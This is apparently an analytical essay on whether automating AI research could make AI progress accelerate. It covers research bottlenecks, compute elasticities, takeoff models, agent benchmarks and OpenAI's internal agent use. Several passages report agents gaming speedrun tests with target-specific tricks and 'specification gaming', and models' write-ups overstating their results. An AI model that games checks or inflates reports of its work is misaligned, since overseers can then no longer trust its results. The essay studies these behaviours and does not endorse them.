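| none | 2.25 times |
| 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 50 per cent | 9 times |
| 75 per cent | 36 times |
| 90 per cent | 225 times |

Automating each further quarter of the tasks multiplies the pace by more than automating the previous quarter did. If AI took over human tasks at a steady rate, its contribution would therefore double faster and faster as fewer tasks were left for humans.

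To make research ten times as fast, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, and that would be enough only if machines were infinitely productive. The more tasks AI takes over, the less productive machines need to be. If it takes over 60 per cent, they must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, while at 80 per cent a tenfold improvement is enough.

Jones supports the case for strong bottlenecks with an example from economics. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not advance millions of times faster. He also thinks the limits vary by field. Very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking, but it might do much less for drug development or particle physics, where much of the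 work is experiments. AI research shares features with both groups, since its products are software but researchers usually have to test them on many chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a later model that also treats research tasks as complements. In this model, better AI technology increases the research work each chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. By design, it excludes the compute needed for experiments, which is the most disputed bottleneck.

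### Is experiment compute the limit?

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea will work until they test it. If a laboratory added a million AI researchers without buying chips, they could propose far more experiments but could not run more of a given size. Tom Davidson examines this constraint in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had suggested borrowing an estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, from US manufacturing, where it is about 0.7. Davidson calculates that, with this value, AI software could never improve more than about 6 times as fast as it does now without more compute. Other estimates from the wider economy give maximums between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

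Laboratories' use of their chips also suggests that experiments matter a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. They also cite a study that found algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale and 1.5 a year at small scale. If some of the best ideas only help in large models, small experiments will miss them.

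Davidson replies that better researchers can make more progress with the same chips. They can choose more promising ideas, learn from smaller experiments and stop failing runs early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for each experiment, so the same chips can run more of them. In a survey mentioned by Forethought, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company instead of the median one. Their median answer was 6 times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but figures from manufacturing leave out this kind of improvement because they measure only the effect of adding workers.

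A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. Davidson points out that those runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. Laboratories can therefore run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly. This is a strong reply to the claim that only large experiments matter. It is a weaker reply to the claim that they are one of several things that matter, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for having fewer large experiments.

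Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the maximum at at least 30 times the current pace. On that view, compute would hardly limit the early stages of a rapid acceleration but could well stop the later ones.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably substitutes.

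The first calculation gave a σ of 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The second counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, so a company with larger models needed more compute for each experiment. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

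The data are too poor to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to measure. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The first result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to make the inputs complements.

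More recent evidence counts slightly against a tight limit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share may have started out tiny, but the company would have had little reason to increase it if it thought extra labour was useless without extra experiments. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. But Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

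Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI systems as the extra labour would reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are complements, and faster researchers will soon need more chips.

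## How an AI system's research output rises with compute

A laboratory can use more chips to get more research from its AI systems by training a better model, letting the model work longer on each task, running more copies at once, or letting those copies run more experiments. These uses compete for the same chips and have different returns. The limits on experiments are as uncertain for AI systems as they are for human researchers, but tests from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what longer runs and more copies achieve.

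### From compute to doubling time

The simplest relation between compute C and research output R is a power law:

R = k·C^a

Here k is a constant and a is the elasticity, the percentage change in output for 1 per cent more compute. If a is 1, doubling compute doubles output. If a is 0.3, doubling compute raises output by only 23 per cent, and output doubles when compute has grown about tenfold. When compute grows at a steady rate,

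doubling time of output = doubling time of compute / a

| Growth of compute per year | Compute doubles every | Output doubles every (a = 1) | Output doubles every (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 100 times | 1.8 months | 1.8 months | 6 months |

Kwa puts the growth of physical compute at threefold. The higher rates are possible only for effective compute, which also counts better algorithms, or for a single use of compute that takes chips from other uses.

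Doubling output every month for a year would require compute to grow about 4,000-fold if a is 1, and about a trillionfold if a is 0.3. No company can buy chips that fast. Monthly doubling could still happen for a while if a laboratory moved existing chips from other work to its AI researchers, or if a were well above 1. The elasticity a can exceed 1 when a model is just becoming reliable enough to be worth using, because a small improvement then makes many more jobs worth delegating.

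Gains from different uses of compute can also combine. If output is proportional to (training compute)^0.3 × (inference compute)^0.4, and both kinds of compute triple every year, the exponents add up to 0.7 and output doubles about every 11 months.

While AI's share of the research is small, its contribution to the pace of research grows roughly in proportion to its output, so both double in about the same time. Later, bottlenecks elsewhere in the laboratory can make the contribution grow more slowly than the output.

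### Davidson's estimate of the transition

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns training. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train an AI system that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. Davidson's median was 10^36 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations.
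2. Estimate how much less it would take to train a system that can do 20 per cent of the tasks. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times less.
3. Estimate how fast the effective compute in the largest training runs will grow between the two points.
4. Divide the gap by the growth rate, with both measured in factors of ten.

The transition takes log(gap) / log(annual growth) years. A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten, so the transition takes four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. Davidson expected growth of more than fivefold a year and thought it could reach a hundredfold. The transition would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and 2 years at a hundredfold.

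Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by how much people earn doing it. It counts AI as able to do a task only if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year. The 20 per cent therefore refers to what AI could soon do, and actual use may come much later.

In 2023 Davidson cited estimates that image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every 10 months, and that the computation a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years. Together these make effective compute grow about threefold a year, which would close the gap in a little over eight years. Davidson expected faster growth than this because spending would also rise and AI would help with research. In his simulations, AI's help shortened the transition by a factor of about 2.5.

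He gave the following probabilities, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100.

| Length of transition | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research | Across the economy, if full ability needs only 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Under 3 years | 50 per cent | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Under 10 years | 80 per cent | 70 per cent | 90 per cent |

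The transition takes longer in AI research because it starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to learn AI research before most other work, so it would already be speeding up its own development by the time it could do 20 per cent of tasks in the whole economy.

The last column shows how much the estimates depend on the difficulty of full automation. Davidson thinks that if full automation needs less computation, the gap is probably smaller too. Developers would also reach the 20 per cent mark while they could still greatly increase the share of the world's chips they use for training.

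The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Training a model three times as large, on three times as much data, takes roughly ten times the compute. If a tenfold gap separates a system that can do few human tasks from one that can do them all, fivefold annual growth would close it in about 17 months. But AI has large advantages in tasks that reward memory or come with plenty of training data, so it could do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson suggests that machines may have taken over more than 80 per cent of the cognitive work people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without coming close to being able to do the rest. Current models have very uneven abilities, so a gap as small as tenfold is hard to believe.

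AI has become much more useful since 2023, when Davidson put its economic impact at under $100 billion a year and doubted that it could readily automate even 1 per cent of tasks. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone was running at about $100 billion a year. Davidson's calculation works through training compute, but reasoning models have since made inference compute a major source of ability. A model can now do harder tasks than its training run alone would suggest if its user pays for more inference compute.

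The third change is the most relevant to the doubling time. Davidson guessed that AI research would run 1.3 times as fast once AI had automated 20 per cent of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast at 40 per cent. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2 times. If that estimate is right, at least one laboratory is well into the research transition, even though national productivity figures have barely moved. This fits Davidson's view that AI research would come first, but productivity figures don't show how much of the wider economy AI could already automate.

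### What a larger budget buys

Giving a trained model more time or money improves its research results, but the improvement soon slows. An early measurement came from PaperBench, a 2025 OpenAI test in which models try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers without seeing the original code. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that OpenAI's o1 model scored 13.2 per cent with basic software and 24.4 per cent with software that made it use its full 12 hours. Tripling the limit to 36 hours raised the score only to 26 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.06.

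A much larger test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. METR (2026) gave AI agents up to $10,000 each, including the cost of experiments, to improve on a record from March, and reported the results in July.

The older models in the test, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their code again. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 per cent and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would have cut training time by about 4 per cent.

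METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

These amounts depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. At $1,000 per 1 per cent improvement, both horizons fall below $200, and at $10,000 they rise to $9,400 and $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, since one contestant had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. The agents' costs were probably higher than necessary, because METR gave them continuous use of 32 chips and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the bill in most runs. A cheaper setup would have produced the same improvements, but METR doubts it would have produced many more.

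For the newer models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of improvement, so an elasticity measured on a small budget will be too high for a large one. Suppose each doubling adds one unit of progress. When the total is 5 units, the next doubling raises it by a fifth, an elasticity of about 0.26. When the total is 10 units, the next doubling raises it by only a tenth, an elasticity of about 0.14.

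Human progress on NanoGPT has been much steadier. The cost of each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If agents' returns stopped falling faster than people's, the two curves would never cross, and agents could replace human work on the problem at any budget. METR points out that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

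### More copies at once

Running ten agents does not give a laboratory ten times the benefit of running one, even if $1,000 of an agent's time is worth more than $1,000 of a person's. METR's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* offers a reason, comparing possible improvements to apples at different heights and noting that each model can reach only so high. One agent soon picks most of the apples within its reach, so the next nine find little that is new. People pick more slowly but can reach higher.

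The Muon optimiser, a new way of adjusting a model during training, is a high apple. Human researchers developed it in the NanoGPT code in 2024, and it cut training time by 21 per cent in one step. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of the code in METR's test, but the contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

If this account is right, running extra copies of a model is most valuable just after a better model arrives, when many new improvements become possible. The value of extra copies would therefore depend on progress in training, and a laboratory couldn't make up for a weak model just by running more copies of it.

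In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam compared experiments on groups of agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He concluded that groups finish many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gain from each added agent shrinks very quickly and may fall to zero. His projections go up to a billion agents, far beyond any experiment, and he acknowledges that he had less data than he wanted.

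There are important exceptions. In an introduction to Naam's essay, the economist Noah Smith writes that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm of agents. In April, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety question of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

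At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, two people working 40 hours each would cost $12,000. The agents therefore closed about four times as much of the gap for 1.5 times the cost. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the resulting method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

### Agent use inside OpenAI

OpenAI's reports of September and November 2026 describe how quickly a real laboratory can increase its use of agents.

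| | Spring 2026 | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily spending on agents | about $50 (April) | over $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily spending at the 90th percentile | | over $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays per human workday | below 1 | 3.1 | 5.7 |

The programmer Simon Willison read the April figure off OpenAI's chart (Willison, 2026). OpenAI values the spending at the list prices that outside customers pay. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, not a day's worth of research. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday means about 25 hours of running time, spread over several agents.

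Spending grew far faster than success rates. Between April and October, the median researcher's spending rose about 48-fold, doubling roughly every month. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help only doubled, from 23 to 46 per cent. Extra spending does not explain all of that increase, because OpenAI also introduced better models.

Dividing growth in the success rate by growth in spending would not give the elasticity of research output, because much of the extra money went on more tasks and the success rate measures only how often each one works. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 agent-workdays to 5.7, and more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October. If agents still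 did the same amount of work per hour and their success rate doubled, they would be completing about 22 times as many tasks.

The research is certainly less than 22 times as valuable, because people give agents the most important suitable work first, then add tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A survey in OpenAI's November report gives a better idea of the total value. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute.

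If a team with agents and 60 per cent of its people does as well as the full team without agents, the agents are worth as much as making the team two thirds larger. The two answers can also be combined to estimate how much the agents speed up research. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, and doubling both people and compute would double its pace, then exponents of about 0.41 for people and 0.59 for compute fit both answers, and the agents make research about 1.23 times as fast. This is a rough estimate based on opinions, and staff may find it hard to imagine losing either colleagues or tools, but the estimate is much closer to the modest estimates of AI's contribution than to the growth in spending.

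Other data also suggest that the agents do useful work. Daily requests to OpenAI's internal technical support fell by more than half between January and the September report, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*. Among people who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record high in August, though available compute had grown too.

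In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention. Success also varied by type of work. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 58 per cent of analysis tasks and 43 per cent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. They answered 72 per cent of technical questions successfully but succeeded at only 29 per cent of jobs that involved building environments for training and testing models.

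Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although researchers working on the first stage of training developed some ideas jointly with the company's coding agent.

### Optimising code and inventing methods

The largest measured gains come from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

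The speedup doubled about four times in 11 months, but its size depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with. Anthropic warns that the figure doesn't represent a speedup in real training. Agents working on NanoGPT were also trying to make training code faster, but contestants had already optimised that code for almost two years, and the best agent gained 1.5 per cent. Frontier laboratories have also optimised their training code for years, so their gains would probably be closer to the NanoGPT result.

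Agents have done much worse when they had to find a new method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though the method was not new to them.

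Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an agent six days to work on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

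The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments, but made no substantial progress on the research questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that they proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

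R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents could each use $3,000 worth of model time, but the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. More money would not have helped these agents, because they had stopped finding worthwhile uses for it.

The study covers only two questions. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed. But other tests have also found that agents are better at tuning than at inventing. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access improve a training method. Newer models chose and ran their experiments much better than older ones, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

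Models can already take on some loosely defined work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one OpenAI model, given only a vague prompt, carried out the later stages of another's training. This kind of post-training mostly applies known techniques, so it is closer to advanced engineering than to invention.

### Why checkable work scales better

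Extra attempts are valuable when a good one can be recognised with little effort. Suppose each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success. With a reliable automatic test, the chance of finding a solution within n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. At first, doubling the number of attempts almost doubles the chance of success, so the elasticity is close to 1. It falls towards zero as success becomes nearly certain.

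Without any test, the agent has to pick one attempt at random, so its chance of picking a good one stays at 1 per cent however many attempts it makes. An unreliable test helps only partly. If it wrongly accepts one bad idea in twenty, it lets through about five bad ideas for every good one, and someone has to sort them out. This was a problem even on NanoGPT, where running the same code twice gives slightly different times, so the more variants an agent tries, the more likely one is to look better by luck.

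Testing new methods can also be very expensive. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, but METR notes that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it learns whether a new method works in its largest models. The same budget then pays for far fewer attempts, so choosing which ideas to try matters much more.

Attempts by copies of one model are not independent either. If the model never generates the right kind of idea, its chance of success on each attempt is zero, however many copies run. Better training can raise that chance above zero, so a new model may achieve something that the old one could not with a thousand times the spending.

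Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the intended work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both found speedrun tricks that were too specific to the target to be useful elsewhere. The maintainer would have accepted the changes behind only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports strong results and rule-bending by Claude Fable 5 in a similar contest with an image classifier.

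How much these limits matter depends on how AI research progresses. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could greatly speed up research without inventing much. But incremental work also requires choosing which problems to fix and which results to trust, and the agents in the Kirgis study failed at those choices.

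Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent.

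## Whether AI's contribution to research speeds up its own growth

If AI's usefulness for research now doubles every year, later doublings could take more or less time. Better AI systems speed up research, which produces better systems sooner, and those speed up research again. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, which slows the cycle. The doubling time shrinks or grows depending on which effect is stronger.

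Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the balance with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to halve the compute needed to run AI. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next halving takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress accelerates. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes four, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same, because the number of papers needed and the number of researchers have both doubled.

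### A model of the feedback

Since 1995, economists have described the growth of knowledge with an equation of this form:

dS/dt = k·R^L·S^(1−B)

Here S is the level of AI software, dS/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and k is a constant. "Software" covers everything that improves AI without more or better chips. S doubles when the same chips can do twice as much research, whether because models need less compute to run or because they are more capable.

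L measures how progress at a given moment scales with effort. If L is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If L is below 1, part of the extra effort is wasted, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. B measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If B is 0.5, the same effort brings half the percentage gain once S has quadrupled.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

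(1/S)·dS/dt = k·R^L·S^(−B)

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Research effort is then proportional to S, so R = a·S for some constant a, and

growth rate = k·a^L·S^(L−B)

Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(L−B), so each doubling takes 2^(B−L) times as long as the last. Doubling times shrink if L is greater than B, grow if L is smaller, and stay constant if the two are equal. Economists usually state the condition as a ratio, r = L/B, which they call the returns to research effort. When r is above 1, progress accelerates and software doubles faster and faster, whereas the reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile doubles at a steady rate once its multiplication factor exceeds 1.

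### From a year to a week

If the first doubling takes D weeks and each one takes q times as long as the last, the time until doublings take one week is (D − 1)/(1 − q) weeks. The table applies this formula to two cases with the same B, the first with q = 0.71 and the second with q = 0.93.

| | L = 1, B = 0.5 | L = 0.6, B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 52 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Third doubling | 26 weeks | 45 weeks |
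| Fifth doubling | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| Ninth doubling | 3 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Doublings needed to reach a weekly pace | 11 | 57 |
| Time to reach a weekly pace | 3.4 years | 15 years |
| Time if the first doubling takes four months | 13 months | 4.7 years |

Progress accelerates in both cases, but in the second the acceleration would be hard to notice for years. In the first case, the first few doublings take most of the 3.4 years, and the doubling time falls from three months to one week in the last ten months. About three weeks later, the equation gives an infinite level of software, so it must become inaccurate before then.

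AI's contribution to research doubles each time S doubles only if L is 1. If L is 0.6, doubling S makes research effort worth about 1.5 times as much, so the contribution takes longer to double than S does.

The four-month start is closer to recent experience. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software halves the computation needed to train a model of given ability every 4.5 months. The initial doubling time could be shorter because full automation would add much more labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current models. Forethought guesses that software might then double every month or two. If the first case starts with a doubling time of one month, it reaches a doubling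 time of one week after 11 weeks.

All these figures assume that AI already does all the research. While people still do much of it, R grows more slowly than S and the feedback is weaker.

### Estimates of the returns

Nobody has measured r for fully automated research, so researchers estimate it from how quickly human effort has improved various kinds of software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for several fields. Its best data is for Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers improve in public. The paper uses 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and measures research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. For four other fields, it has only an average rate of improvement over several years, and measures effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

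| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90 per cent intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1. The chess estimate, which uses the best data, is slightly below 1, but the difference could easily be due to chance. For the US economy as a whole, the same method gave about 0.25, though the data gave only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all.

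Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models, the field closest to the question. Their central estimate for language models was about 1.9, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. They again measured effort by the number of papers, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, many language models use a design feature that came largely from computer vision.

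Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning, which gave an L of 1.40 and a B of 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months, doubling roughly every two weeks.

This timetable is less certain than the value of r behind it. Erdil and colleagues show that when effort and software both grow steadily, researchers can estimate the ratio of L to B from the data but learn very little about either number separately. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between L and B. If both were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching ten times the pace would take about 32 months instead of 17. An L of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the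 number of researchers more than doubles the progress they make at that moment. An analysis of many earlier studies, which Erdil and colleagues cite, found fairly strong diminishing returns.

The historical estimates may also credit researchers with some progress that came from having more chips for experiments, since computing power grew rapidly over the same years. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* therefore concludes that the data are not strong evidence for runaway growth in software alone, even though r may well be above 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the chess and software estimates. It considers the evidence inconclusive but runaway growth plausible enough to prepare for.

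Other omissions could make the true returns higher. Most estimates count only improvements in training efficiency, and leave out better tools around the model and new abilities that cannot be measured as a reduction in compute. Forethought allowed for these and guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and the second range allows for either acceleration or slowdown.

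### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose latest version dates from September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI systems already meet the condition. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any more people or chips. Their condition is that three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

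1. The returns to research effort. They use 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's capabilities index. This is the unknown.
3. The number of index points that come from better algorithms. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points.

The second number therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new index point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

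The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI benefited engineers. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. If that gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9 per cent to labour productivity. With Kwa's lower estimate of 2.5 times, each point added about 6 per cent. Adjusting for limited experiment compute with Redwood Research's formula reduces that to about 3 per cent.

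AI can speed up research a great deal without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. A laboratory might work twice as fast because of AI and still need new chips and staff to go any faster.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and two of its inputs could change the answer. The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The returns to research, r, are also uncertain. The paper lists a newer estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent.

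However, dividing the growth of output by the growth of inputs can greatly overstate r. This shortcut works only when both have grown steadily for a long time. For the chess program it gave 2.4, almost three times the result of the more careful method. Correcting an error of that size here would raise the threshold to over 40 per cent. The safest reading is that the models of early 2026 probably did not meet the condition, and that the data are too weak to estimate how far short they fell.

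Cunningham and colleagues also weigh less formal evidence. They cite the growing use of coding agents inside OpenAI and the improvement in Claude's choice of next research steps as evidence for acceleration. They also cite two forecasts. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns full automation, which would lead to acceleration only if the returns were high enough.

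They cite several reasons to doubt acceleration, including limited compute and data and how quickly agents run out of improvements they can make. Investors may also be unable to keep paying for more compute if the economy grows too slowly, and local opposition to data centres could slow construction. Developers had cancelled $85 billion of US projects over three years.

They think that, in the near term, AI is more likely to speed up only code optimisation and other checkable work than to speed up research broadly. The acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can improve only one stage of training, then once that stage takes little time, further progress will depend on the other stages, as Amdahl's law implies. A doubling time measured during such a spurt would be very short but would not last.

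Income from AI creates a second, slower loop. Better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and data to build still better models. The growth model above assumes a fixed number of chips, so it leaves this loop out. Epoch AI points out that software and hardware together can produce runaway growth under weaker conditions than software alone, although new chips and data centres take far longer to build than new software does to install.

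### What could stop the acceleration

The most serious objection is that compute limits experiments. If research follows the Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of two thirds on compute, roughly compute's share of a laboratory's research costs, only the labour part grows with S, so only a third of L counts. An L of 1 becomes 0.33, which is below a B of 0.5, so the first case in the table would slow down, with each doubling taking 12 per cent longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill found that the same correction lowers all their central estimates of r to below 1.

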